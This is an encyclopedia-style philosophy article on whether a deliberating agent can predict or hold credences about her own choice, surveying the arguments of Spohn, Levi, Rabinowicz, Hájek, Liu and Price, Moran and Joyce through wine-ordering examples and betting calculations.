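# Self-prediction and choice: whether an agent can predict what it is deciding

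## What it means to decide and to predict one's own choice

In the philosophical debate, self-prediction means forming a belief, or a degree of belief, about which option one will take while still choosing among the options. This is narrower than everyday predictions about oneself, such as that one will be asleep by midnight or will lose tomorrow's match. Some philosophers hold that nobody can predict a choice while still making it, or that nobody should. Logicians and computer scientists have separate results on how far any predictor, human or machine, can be right about an agent that hears the prediction before it acts. The two literatures share examples and some vocabulary, and readers can easily mistake work in one for support for claims in the other.

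*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) gives the example of someone who has not yet decided whether to have red or white wine with dinner. Suppose you are that person, and a friend has watched you order red on nine of the last ten such evenings. She puts the chance of red tonight at about 0.9, and nobody objects. You remember the same evenings and may also notice a slight leaning towards white that she cannot see, so your evidence is at least as good as hers. Unlike her, you can also settle the question by reading the wine list and ordering, while she has to watch you to find out.

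Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws the same contrast using the example of throwing a match. Predicting that you will lose is different from deciding to throw the match, although either way you end up believing that you will lose. Your recent form might support the prediction, while a bribe might support the decision.

### Credences, bets and expected utility

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against several actions, called options, in order to settle which to do. An option has to be up to the person, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, adds that whether an action is up to her is always relative to some model of her decision. For example, going from one place to another is an option in a model that ignores possible hindrances, but not in one that follows every step of the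 way, because she can then assign probabilities to arriving given a particular sequence of steps.

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. An act credence, which Hájek calls an "option-credence", is a person's credence that she will take a particular one of the options she is now choosing among. A person can have a credence without making a forecast. For each of a million lottery tickets, Hájek has a credence of one in a million that it will win, but he doesn't forecast which ticket will win.

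Theorists usually measure credences with bets. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" founded the modern theory of subjective probability, thought the old method of proposing a bet "fundamentally sound". He remarked that we bet all our lives, since whoever goes to the station bets that a train will run. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002), calls a bet fair for you if you would as readily sell it as buy it. He defines your betting rate for a proposition as the price of a fair bet on it divided by the stake, which is the sum the winner collects. If 90 is your fair price for a bet that pays 200, your betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45. A good part of the dispute over act credences is about whether your credence is the same thing as your betting rate.

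Expected utility is the remaining piece of equipment. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Say the kitchen will send out either beef or fish, and your credence in beef is 0.7. You value red wine with beef at 10 and with fish at 4, white wine with beef at 5 and with fish at 9. Then:

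EU(red) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

EU(white) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2

So you should order the red. Every probability in the calculation concerns the kitchen. You never needed a probability that you would order red, and Spohn's case against act credences starts from this observation. (Not every decision theory leaves them out, but this simple one does.)

### Three claims about predicting a choice

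"You cannot predict your own choice" can mean at least three things.

The claim that an agent cannot predict its own choice can mean that a deliberator cannot be certain which option she will take. The argument for this weak thesis is that if you already know for sure you will order the red wine, you have nothing left to deliberate about. The thesis is mainly about what it means for a choice to be open to someone, and it applies only to the person choosing. You still have to decide what to order even if your friend is certain what you will choose.

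The weak thesis is also much weaker than a claim about free will. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, nearly all sides in the free will debate agree that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom, but they disagree about what that belief is. Some take it to be a belief in libertarian freedom, which determinism would rule out. Others require only that the matter be open as far as the deliberator knows, which is compatible with determinism. The weak thesis requires no more than this, so a determinist can accept it.

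A much bolder claim, the strong thesis, is that a deliberator cannot, or should not, have any credence about which option she will take. This rules out a credence of one-half for each wine, as well as two-thirds for the red because she is leaning that way. Most authors now call this the crowding-out thesis, after the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", but they interpret it differently. Hájek, who rejects it, states it as the claim that you cannot rationally have such credences. Spohn states it as a rule for building models, on which no adequate model of a decision contains probabilities for the acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, treat it largely as a matter of what "credence" means. If a credence is by definition a disposition to accept certain gambles, then a gamble on your own order merely adds a prize to one of the wines, and your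 response shows which prize you want rather than what you expect.

These differences determine what would count as a counterexample. Suppose a diner who is still choosing a wine says she is about 60 per cent likely to have the red. If she is reporting a real credence, the claim that nobody can have such a credence while deliberating is false. Her report is still compatible with the view that she ought not to have it, or that it has no use in her deliberation. Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes another version, on which it is irrational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence or predictions about what you are likely to do. A diner could have a credence of 0.9 and still obey that rule, as long as she gave it no weight. All of these versions apply only to the deliberator, so they place no limits on a friend's credence about what she will choose.

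The remaining claim is that no predictor is right about every agent that receives its prediction. If the friend announces her forecast before you order, and you have resolved to order whichever wine she does not name, red or white, she will be wrong however much she knows about you. An agent of this kind is contrapredictive. A diagonal argument makes the point general by constructing, for any predictor, an agent that acts contrary to its prediction. The claim is one of logic and has no premise about rationality or the first person, so a simple device that reverses its input would serve as well as a diner. Most importantly, it limits what outside observers can predict, which the weak and strong theses do not.

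The diagonal result applies only to revealed predictions, those that reach the agent before it acts. If your friend writes "white" on a napkin and keeps it folded, she may well be right, even about a diner who would have defied her if she had said it aloud. The result also requires an agent who would defy the prediction, and many diners would hear "red" and order red anyway.

The strong thesis is the only one of these claims that entails another. It entails the weak thesis, because someone with no probability for ordering red does not have a probability of 1 for it. Hájek closes his paper by promising himself a glass of wine, "highly confident, but not certain" that he will choose the red, which is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one. The diagonal result supports neither thesis. A contrary diner can have a credence of one-half in red until her friend announces a forecast,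 and can work out what she will order as soon as she hears it. She can therefore have probabilities for her own choice even though her friend cannot announce a correct forecast to her.

### The weak and strong theses stated exactly

Rabinowicz gave the formulations that later authors argue over. On his weak thesis, an agent who is making a choice does not assign probability 1 or 0 to any of her options. On his strong thesis, she assigns them no probabilities at all. He notes that some authors state the weak thesis in terms of belief or knowledge instead of certainty, which matters because one can believe something without being certain of it.

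Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepted Rabinowicz's strong thesis in substance but called the weak thesis, as worded, false. One reason, which he describes as a quibble, is that you are certain you will order exactly one of the two wines, and that is already a prediction about your choice with probability 1. The more important reason is that being a serious possibility for someone, which Levi defines as not being ruled out by their full beliefs, is not the same as having a probability above zero. If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one-half with probability 1, so the probability that it does anything else is 0. Yet you have not ruled out other outcomes, since an endless run of heads contradicts nothing you believe about the coin.

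Levi's weak thesis is therefore that a deliberator should judge each of her options to be a serious possibility. Rabinowicz's version entails Levi's, but Levi's allows an option to have probability 0. The two can differ when there are infinitely many options. If you could stop pouring at any exact level in the glass, and thought all levels equally likely, each level would have probability 0 even though you had ruled none of them out. The correction makes little practical difference when there are two wines on the list, but it shows that "she cannot be certain" is a claim about what her beliefs exclude, which no probability can fully express.

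Levi also restates the strong thesis to close some gaps. If water is added to the choice between the red and the white, the deliberator may give probability 1 to "I will take one of the three" and 0 to "I will take none". She should assign no probability at all to any claim that narrows the choice among the three, including "red or white". Nor should she assign a range of probabilities, because Levi wants the set of permissible probability distributions over her options to be empty.

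The strong thesis does leave her conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a headache given that she drinks red. But it spreads to any event whose probability depends on what she does, as both Spohn and Rabinowicz note. Let E be such an event and A the act. The probability calculus then gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and you think a headache is 40 per cent likely if you drink red and 10 per cent likely if you drink white. If your credence in having a headache is 0.25, then your credence in ordering red must be (0.25 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1), which is one-half. So anyone who claims that you have no credence about which wine you will order while you are choosing must also claim that you have none about whether you will get a headache.

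Whether the theses apply to future choices is less settled. Levi limits the strong thesis to the choice you are making now, so you can predict what you will order next Tuesday just as you predict what other people will order. Spohn interpreted the remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter as a probability about his circumstances, meaning that he was very unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts was best. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn later allowed probabilities for one's own future acts, while the philosopher Frederic Schick applied the weak thesis even to choices that a person only expects to face.

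Rabinowicz also mentions a milder reading of both theses. A person might be able to predict her choice when she considers herself as an observer would, but not when she considers it as a deliberator, and she can switch freely between the two perspectives. This is easier to believe than the claim that her credence disappears when she starts choosing from the wine list and returns when she stops. But it is also a much weaker claim, since it lets her have the credence a moment later without having decided anything in between.

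### Early history

Rabinowicz traces the background to Kant, who held that we can view an action either as a natural event with causes or from the standpoint of freedom. Kant applied both views to everyone's actions. The crowding-out thesis limits the standpoint of freedom to the deliberator while she is deliberating.

Ramsey had come close to this by 1929. *General Propositions and Causality*, which R. B. Braithwaite edited for publication after Ramsey's death in 1930, discusses a person who asks what will happen if she does this or that. In passages quoted by Liu and Price, Ramsey says she can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without any definite degree of belief in the act, the act "not being an intellectual problem". She is not trying to discover whether she will do it, because it is in her power to make it true or false. A footnote makes an exception for the future, where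 one can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating one's future self. The claim that she needs no definite degree of belief in the act fits poorly with Ramsey's own theory of 1926, which assumed an agent with opinions about all propositions.

For the next few decades philosophers mostly discussed certainty and knowledge. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, examined the certainty a person has about her future action from having decided on it, rather than from evidence. Carl Ginet, in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962), argued that nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it. He concluded that decisions have no causes, a much stronger claim than the weak thesis requires. Rabinowicz counts Ginet, the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey among the proponents of the weak thesis.

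Spohn's 1977 paper moved the argument from certainty to probability. He was comparing formal models of decision and wanted a principle that would exclude Jeffrey's, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to any other proposition. He thought the principle hardly needed mentioning, and wrote that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to suppose that a person has subjective probabilities for things under her control. Levi, who credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the strong thesis, defended it from 1989 onwards and coined the slogan. His position is more guarded than the slogan suggests. He says that a deliberator's credences about her own acts would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation and that she should not use them to set her betting rates, but he does not say that she contradicts herself by having them.

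Hájek finds it obvious that a deliberator may assign probabilities to her own acts. He reasons that she is uncertain what she will do and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so we should expect these probabilities to be allowed until someone shows otherwise. Spohn argued against them on the grounds that they play no role in choosing and that bets on one's own acts cannot reveal them, not on the feeling that they are absurd.

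## Arguments that a deliberator has no probability for her own choice

The most concrete arguments for the strong thesis assume that a person's credences are her betting rates. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) write in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that this assumption has long been common. On this view, a person with no betting rate for a proposition has no credence in it. Spohn and Levi both argue that betting rates break down when someone bets on what she is about to do, though they identify different problems.

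### Spohn's betting argument

Suppose a glass of red is worth 8 to you and a glass of white is worth 10. While you are deciding which to order, a bookmaker offers you a bet that costs P and pays a stake S if you order the red, both in the same units as the wine's value. If you take the bet and order the red, you end up with 8 + S − P. If you decline the bet and order the white, you end up with 10. So the bet is worth taking only if S − P is more than 2.

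You would therefore refuse to pay 0.01 for a stake of 1, even though the odds are 99 to 1, because the most you could gain is 0.99, which doesn't make up for the worse wine. Yet you would pay 90 for a stake of 100, because a gain of 10 makes the red the better order. If you had a betting rate for ordering the red, it would have to be at most 0.01 given your refusal and at least 0.9 given your acceptance.

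Selling the bet doesn't give you a betting rate either. If you sell the bookmaker a bet on the red, you can keep his money and order the white. With a stake of 100, you would buy at any price below 98 and sell at any price above 0, but a betting rate requires your highest buying price to equal your lowest selling price.

Spohn makes the argument in a few lines. Its steps are:

1. If you have a credence in a proposition, you have a betting rate for it, so the ratio of price to stake settles which bets on it you will accept.
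2. You accept a bet on one of your present options if the net gain, S − P, is enough to make that option your favourite, and otherwise you refuse it.
3. Bets with the same ratio can have very different net gains. (You would refuse to pay 2 for a stake of 3, but you would pay 20 for a stake of 30.)
4. So you have no betting rate for any of your present options.
5. So you have no credence that you will take it.

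Rabinowicz points out that the second step tacitly assumes you are certain to order the red once you have bet on it. If you pay 90 for the stake of 100 and then order the white out of habit, you end up with 10 − 90 = −80 instead of 18. If q is your probability of following through, the bet is worth taking only if 18q − 80(1 − q) is more than 10, so q has to be above about 0.92. If you have any real doubt about following through, the price of the bet matters as well as the net gain. Being in full control of your order doesn't remove this doubt, because betting on the red and deciding to order it are separate acts.

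An agent could be certain of following through if she were certain of always doing what is best. But if she could also work out what is best, she would be certain what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn would then be arguing for the strong thesis from a premise that conflicts with the weak thesis, even though the strong thesis entails the weak one.

Rabinowicz therefore offers a repaired version that only requires you to think you would probably follow through. Before the bookmaker offers a bet, you think you are unlikely to order the red, since you like it less. Once he offers you a bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if you order the red, you expect to take it and then order the red, so his offer has raised your probability for the red. But a betting rate is supposed to be a disposition you have whether or not anyone makes you an offer, so it cannot measure a probability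 that changes with the offer.

He objects that the repaired version proves too much. An offer made today on what you will drink next Tuesday would raise your probability of drinking red that day in the same way, so you would have no credences about your future acts either. Levi does not want that conclusion. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argues that Spohn's principle is better read as covering acts a person can perform now than acts she can only perform later.

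A defender could try to protect credences about future choices by imagining bets that you forget as soon as you accept them. A forgotten bet on next Tuesday's wine gives you no motive next Tuesday, so the price you would pay for it can measure your credence today. You have no time to forget a bet on tonight's wine, because you are choosing the wine and the bet together. You are then making one choice among four combinations of a wine and a bet, which is how Levi sets up his argument.

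### Levi's betting argument

Levi considers a bet on the option you prefer. Say the bookmaker offers you a stake of 1 if you order the white, at a price P. You now have four options:

| What you do | What it is worth to you |
|---|---|
| Take the bet and order the white | 10 + 1 − P |
| Refuse the bet and order the white | 10 |
| Take the bet and order the red | 8 − P |
| Refuse the bet and order the red | 8 |

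At any price below 1, your best option is to take the bet and order the white, and at exactly 1 you still lose nothing by taking it. So the most you would pay is the whole stake, and your betting rate for the white is 1. If your betting rate is your credence, you are certain that you will order the white. Levi adds that, since you would pay the full stake rather than slightly less, this is absolute certainty, which rules out the red as a serious possibility. The same method gives a rate of 0 for the red as long as the stake is below 2, because a bet that small could never make ordering the red the better choice.

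Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do either alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be prepared to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he isn't prepared to accelerate if he doubts that he would swerve. Similarly, you may be prepared to bet on the white and order it, yet be wary of paying 1 for a stake of 1 if there is any chance that you will order the red. Rabinowicz thinks that only the price you would pay for the bet on its own could be your betting rate.

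Levi answered in 2007 that the scenario rules out this doubt. By hypothesis, "take the bet and order the white" is one of your options, and treating something as an option means being sure that you will carry it out if you choose it. He also denied that you have a betting rate independent of your circumstances. Someone who can accept or refuse the bet but has no say over the wine may well have an ordinary betting rate for the white, because she isn't deliberating about the wine and so deliberation doesn't prevent her from predicting the order.

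Levi seems right about which options are on offer, but his answer makes it hard to see why the price should measure a belief. Whatever you had expected to order before the offer, you would pay the full stake because you can make sure that the bet wins. Levi largely agrees. He says that if a deliberator has a betting rate for one of her options, it doesn't reveal how probable she thinks the act is. He explains that his argument was always meant to be conditional on credences and betting rates being the same, although he had not said so in earlier versions.

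A tie between the two wines makes the argument harder to accept even on that condition. If each is worth 10 to you, you would lose nothing by paying 1 for a bet that returns 1 if you order the red, and then ordering it. The same is true of the white. Rabinowicz points out that your betting rate would then be 1 for each wine, which is incoherent. Levi responds that no rational person would take both bets at 1 each, and that the tie fixes only your rate for "red or white", which is 1. But Rabinowicz had specified that you may take either bet but not both, and applying Levi's method to each bet separately still gives a rate of 1 for each.

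### Bets that change what they are about

Hájek would give up identifying credences with betting rates, whoever the agent is. He falls asleep every night, so he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself still awake at five in the morning, trying to win. The bet changes how likely he is to fall asleep, so his attitude to it doesn't measure the confidence he had before it. A bet on what you will order changes how likely you are to order it in much the same way.

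Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, make the general point that a person's degree of belief in a proposition can differ from the degree of belief that takes into account how the bet, or the chance to bet, might affect that proposition. Her betting follows the second. The two are the same when she expects the bet to have no effect on the proposition and learns nothing about it from the offer.

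Hájek adds that elsewhere Levi himself rejects the identification of credences with betting behaviour. Some philosophers argue that a person who revises her credences in the wrong way over time can be led into a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though she considers each one fair. Levi responded that she would see the loss coming and turn some of the bets down. But she would then be refusing bets that are fair according to her credences, so her betting behaviour would not match her credences.

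Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement in which bets could still measure act credences. The bookmaker offers you a commitment to either buy or sell a bet on the red, whichever he later demands, at a price C and a stake S. You have no idea which he will demand, so accepting gives you no extra motive to order the red or to avoid it. If p is your credence in ordering the red, buying has an expected value of pS − C and selling has an expected value of C − pS. Suppose that, when you have no probabilities to use, you judge each choice by its worst expected value. You will then accept the commitment only if neither amount is below 0, which happens only when C/S = p. If your credence is 0.3 and the stake is 1, you would accept at a price of 0.3. At 0.4 you would refuse, because you would expect to lose 0.1 if you had to buy.

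Rabinowicz admits that the arrangement is not practical. As soon as you suspect that the bookmaker will make you buy, you have a reason to order the red. The rule of judging by the worst case is also controversial. Still, the arrangement shows that a credence in your own act could have a consistent connection with betting even though ordinary bets can't measure it. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, similarly concludes that such credences are not incoherent but only "difficult to measure".

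A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the interference arises from circular reasoning. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes a principle against cycles in choice, similar to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with the logical paradoxes. He uses it to derive the restrictions that Levi and Spohn place on predicting one's own choices. According to Liu and Price, Gaifman thinks classical Bayesian decision theory should exclude act credences because they involve circularities that nobody can rationally justify within the theory.

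Liu and Price agree that Ramsey's system has no place for act credences, but that is a conclusion about one theory, and they find the system trivially easy to extend. They imagine a digital assistant in the agent's pocket that calculates probabilities for his next acts from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. A model that uses the agent's credences where he has them and the assistant's where he doesn't will contain act credences. The example shows that whether an agent has act credences can depend on what counts as the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent himself has any credence about what he will do.

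### The idleness argument

Spohn's other argument does not depend on bets:

1. Which act you choose depends on how much you like the results that each act might have, and on how probable you think those results are if you do it.
2. Your probability of doing the act plays no part in this.
3. So nobody could tell from your choices or preferences what that probability is.
4. A decision model should contain only the beliefs and desires that show themselves in choices and preferences.
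5. So a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts.

According to Rabinowicz, Spohn has said in private communication that this argument is what makes the strong thesis so intuitively plausible. But the argument's conclusion is only about models, so it doesn't show that you have no credence about which wine you will order.

Edward Elliott, in a manuscript that Hájek quotes, shows why the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. In the standard theory, how much you value an event you can't influence makes no difference to your choice. Suppose sunshine tomorrow is worth 5 to you and you think it 60 per cent likely. This adds 3 to the value of ordering either wine, so the white is worth 13 and the red 11, and the difference is still 2. You clearly value sunshine, even though this doesn't affect which wine you choose.

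Spohn discusses such constants when criticising Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which only the consequences of acts have utilities. He warns that the value of the circumstances cancels out only when it is independent of the value of the consequences. If you like white wine better in the sunshine, the weather doesn't add the same value to both orders. Elliott's parallel therefore holds only for the independent cases, but one such case is enough to show that an attitude can exist without affecting a choice.

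Hájek also objects that the primary role of credences is to record how uncertain someone is, rather than to guide choices. He thinks they matter for inference too, and for what she believes outright. Levi disagrees about probabilities in particular. He thinks they serve to evaluate options by expected value, in scientific inquiry as much as in practical life, and that a probability that can't do this has no useful function. He accepts that other measures of degree of belief have other functions, and favours one that builds on Shackle's work.

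But being useless is not a reason to abandon a credence. Rabinowicz argues that a defender of the strong thesis would have to show that act credences do some harm in deliberation. You might have had good evidence this morning that you would order the red tonight, and starting to deliberate doesn't weaken that evidence. Hájek notes that dropping the credence while you deliberate would break the usual rule of revising credences only in response to evidence. He thinks this is a particular problem for Levi, who holds that any change of view needs to be justified as a good choice given the goals of the inquiry. It isn't clear what goal dropping the credence would serve.

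One of Hájek's examples shows how strange the change would be. Someone knows a great deal about an agent's options, tastes and habits, but not who the agent is. She uses this knowledge to form credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. On the strong thesis, she should then no longer have any credences about the choice. If she had thought from the start that she might be the agent, she would have had to avoid forming them.

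Rabinowicz also thinks that act credences may help you deliberate. If you find an option unattractive at first and think you are very unlikely to choose it, you can spend less time on it. A defender of Spohn could answer that you are then using the credence in a different decision, about what to consider next. When you make that decision, your order is still a later choice, and Levi does not object to probabilities for later choices. More ambitious theories use act credences in the choice itself, by having the agent revise them as she deliberates. If any of those theories is right, Spohn's second premise is false.

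### The vacuity argument

Levi's best-known argument is about what principles of rational choice are for. An option is admissible if those principles permit it. Following Hájek's reconstruction, with some steps combined, the argument goes:

1. Principles of rational choice sometimes rule out an option that is available to the agent.
2. They rule out nothing if all the available options are admissible.
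3. So in some choices an available option is inadmissible. Suppose that a rational agent facing such a choice has credences about which option she will take.
4. She must then be certain that she will choose an admissible option.
5. So only the admissible options are serious possibilities for her.
6. By the weak thesis, an option that is not a serious possibility for her is not available to her. So all her available options are admissible, which contradicts the third step.
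7. So a rational agent facing such a choice has no credences about which option she will take.

If a white wine is worth 10 to you and a red 8, and you are sure that you will choose rationally, then you are sure that you will order the white. The red is then no longer available to you, so a principle telling you to order the better wine rules nothing out. Levi finds this unacceptable because he wants people to be able to use such principles to check their own choices. He accepts that a person can coherently regard herself as having only one option, so he addresses his argument to people who think that the principles should sometimes rule out something a person could otherwise have chosen.

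Hájek's first reply is the case of a tie. If the red and the white are equally good, every available option is admissible, but you still have a genuine choice to make. You might toss a coin you know to be fair, and then your credence in each should be one-half. Levi could say that once you leave the matter to the coin, you are no longer choosing your order but waiting to find out what it is. Even so, his argument doesn't cover a tie like this, because it applies only when some available option is inadmissible.

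The claim that she must be certain of choosing rationally is easier to dispute. Hájek points out that whether a person is rational on a given occasion depends on facts about her, and her evidence about those facts is rarely conclusive. She may also doubt that she will still be rational when the moment comes, or that she will choose at all. If you are 95 per cent confident that you will order the better wine, the white, then the red is still a serious possibility, and the principle still rules out an option. Levi would reply that you can't stay at 95 per cent, because a bet on the white would raise your probability to 1. But this reply assumes that betting rates are credences. The vacuity argument therefore depends on the betting argument, and anyone who rejects the betting argument has no reason to accept this step.

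Game theorists also often assume that all the players know that all of them are rational, which makes each player certain of her own rationality. Levi considers the conflict a serious problem for results that rest on this assumption. Rabinowicz doubts that game theory needs the assumption in games where everyone moves once. He suggests assuming only that each player believes the others are rational, believes that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. A player needs to predict what the others will do, but she can work out her own best move without first predicting whether she will make it.

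Even if you are certain you will choose rationally, you may not know which choice is rational. You can be sure that you will order the best wine for the price from a list of forty without knowing which one it is, and each wine remains a serious possibility until you rule it out. Hájek therefore denies that certainty about choosing an admissible option leaves only the admissible options as serious possibilities. He considers the reply that Levi has in mind an ideally rational agent, who sees at once which options are admissible. But such an agent never deliberates, so the argument would instead show that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

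The remaining step depends on what "available" means. The natural reading is that an option is available to you if you are able to take it, and being certain that you will order the white doesn't make you unable to order the red. Levi, however, counts an option as available only if your beliefs don't rule it out. Rabinowicz grants him this for the sake of argument but calls it controversial. Hájek thinks this reading makes the second premise less plausible, since you can still use a principle to confirm that you were right to rule out the red.

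Hieronymi argues against even the weak thesis. She distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that a person's decisions cannot affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in her deciding whether to fall ill. In other cases a person is certain of an outcome that depends on her decision, because she is certain what she will decide. Hieronymi accepts that a deliberator has to regard the future as open in the sense that it depends on her decision, but denies that this makes it uncertain.

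An opponent could say that anyone so certain has already decided. Hieronymi answers with an example. Your therapist is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her, so you are confident too. But you don't yet see the reasons as she predicts you will, and you haven't decided. As you gradually come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her prediction, and if anything you grow more impressed by how well she knows you. The example persuasively shows that confidence doesn't stop a person from deciding. It is less clear that you would be certain in Levi's sense, which requires ruling out every other possibility, because most people who trusted their therapist would still leave some room for her to be wrong.

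Hájek also notices that the argument doesn't stop someone from having credences about some of her options and not others. If you were choosing among red wine, white wine and water, you might have a credence about the water but none about either wine separately. None of Levi's premises rules this out, although his conclusion also excludes it.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa defended a related position in "Can Free Choice Be Known?" (1994). Hájek counts him as a supporter of the crowding-out thesis, but says that Gilboa, like Spohn, presents it mainly as a claim about how theorists should model rational agents. We test such a claim by checking whether a theory that includes act credences accounts well for some choices that other theories handle badly.

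### What survives for an agent that needs time to think

Levi's argument works best for an agent that knows immediately which of its options is best. Hájek cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that such an agent would have no use for deliberation. An agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs has nothing left to work out. Other agents need time to work out which option is best, and this changes what the betting argument shows.

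Suppose you are choosing between an unfamiliar Riesling and an unfamiliar Chablis. One is worth 60 to you with tonight's food and the other only 10, and you can find out which is which by reading the menu for another minute. You are now 70 per cent confident that the Riesling is better. If you ordered it now, its expected value would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. If you keep reading, you can expect 60, provided you are sure to order whichever wine turns out to be better.

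The bookmaker now offers you a bet that pays 1 if you order the Riesling. A prize of 1 can't make up for a difference of 50 between the wines, so the bet won't change what you order. If you buy it at price P and keep reading, you can expect 60 + 0.7 − P, compared with 60 if you refuse, so you would pay up to 0.7. You have a betting rate for your own order, and it equals your credence because neither the bet nor the offer interferes with what you will do. Once you have finished reading, you would pay up to the full stake for a small bet on the better wine, as Levi said.

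Levi could describe this as a choice in two stages, in which you first decide whether to keep reading and then what to order. He allows a person at the first stage to have credences about the second. But on this description the strong thesis doesn't apply to the minute you spend reading the menu, which most people would call deliberating. It applies only once you have worked out the answer and only have to order.

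Spohn's argument that a deliberator has no use for probabilities of her own choices is stronger. If the waiter arrives early and you have to order at once, you should have the Riesling, because it is probably the better wine. Your credence of 0.7 that you would have ordered it anyway adds nothing to that reason.

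## Why a deliberator may set aside evidence about her own choice

Another defence of the crowding-out thesis starts from how people answer questions about their own minds, and does not use bets. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory for evidence about yourself. But if she asks whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window, answering a question about your belief by considering the weather. The philosopher Roy Edgley called this the transparency of one's own thinking.

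### Two ways of knowing your own mind

Richard Moran develops Edgley's idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which distinguishes two kinds of inquiry into one's own mind. A theoretical inquiry ends in a true description of a state of mind, which can be anyone's, including your past self's. A deliberative inquiry ends when you form or endorse an attitude. If you look out of the window and conclude that it is raining, you also come to know that you believe it is raining. Moran argues that nobody could manage with theoretical inquiry alone. Someone who treated all her thoughts as evidence about herself would never make up her mind about anything, so she would have no beliefs for the evidence to be about.

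Moran thinks the same holds for action. When a waiter asks what you are going to drink, you think about the wines and the food rather than your habits. Your answer still expresses ordinary knowledge about a particular person, which the waiter can pass on to the bar.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, use Moran's account to derive a version of the crowding-out thesis:

1. You can ask what you believe, or what you will do, either theoretically or deliberatively.
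2. While you are making up your mind whether something is true, "do I believe it?" becomes the question of whether it is true, so you are no longer asking it theoretically.
3. In the same way, while you are choosing a wine, "will I order the red?" becomes the question of whether to order it.
4. A credence based on evidence about yourself answers the theoretical question.
5. So you can't reach such a credence about your order while you are choosing.

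Liu and Price illustrate the third step with a guest at a bed and breakfast who says every morning that he expects to order toast the next day, and then never does. After a week, the owner sarcastically asks him whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order it. He might struggle with the second question for practical reasons. He may be unable to think about both questions at once before breakfast, his decision may make the forecast pointless, or his expectations may keep changing while he decides. But Liu and Price think the main difficulty is that, for someone deciding whether to have toast, the second question is just the first one again.

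But the guest could sensibly reply, "Probably not, I never do, but let me think." This would help the owner judge how much bread to cut, and the guest would not yet have turned down the toast. So the two questions can have different answers even while he is deciding.

Hieronymi also separates predicting from deciding, but she denies that doing one rules out doing the other. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your prediction won't get you walking. You still have to decide to go, and you will do so by considering what is good about a walk. You can do this while remembering the chip. You might even decide to leave now because you expect to end up walking anyway and would rather not wait.

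Some philosophers compare the two inquiries to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. Hájek replies that you can have a credence without being aware of it, as you can with a belief. He adds that committees deliberate too, and people ascribe beliefs to them, although a committee has no inner point of view to switch.

Liu and Price allow that an earlier credence may remain stored while you deliberate, but they doubt that it is still your credence in the full sense. They imagine that Miss Marple, the fictional detective, was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, then found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she is 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors, because her view is now unsettled. Liu and Price use the example to answer Hájek's complaint that credences shouldn't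 vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Anyone who takes time to update her beliefs will have gaps like this.

The example shows that such gaps can be harmless, but not that they always occur. Marple's old figure is out of date because she has new evidence she hasn't yet weighed. Opening the wine list, however, doesn't change your evidence about your past orders. Transparency explains why that evidence is no substitute for choosing, but you could still have a credence based on it while you choose.

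### Decisions that supply their own evidence

Joyce rejects the crowding-out thesis but thinks there is a correct idea behind it. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he holds that a rational agent who is deliberating may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

His argument starts from what it means to regard an act as under your control. If you regard your order as under your control, then

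P(you order white | you decide on white) = 1

P(you order white | you decide on red) = 0.

Your past orders are therefore evidence about tonight's order only insofar as they are evidence about what you will decide. Joyce argues that beliefs about your own decisions are self-fulfilling. On his view, you decide on the white by becoming certain that you have decided on it. Having ordered red on nine of the last ten evenings can't make your new belief false, because your decision gives you stronger evidence than that record does.

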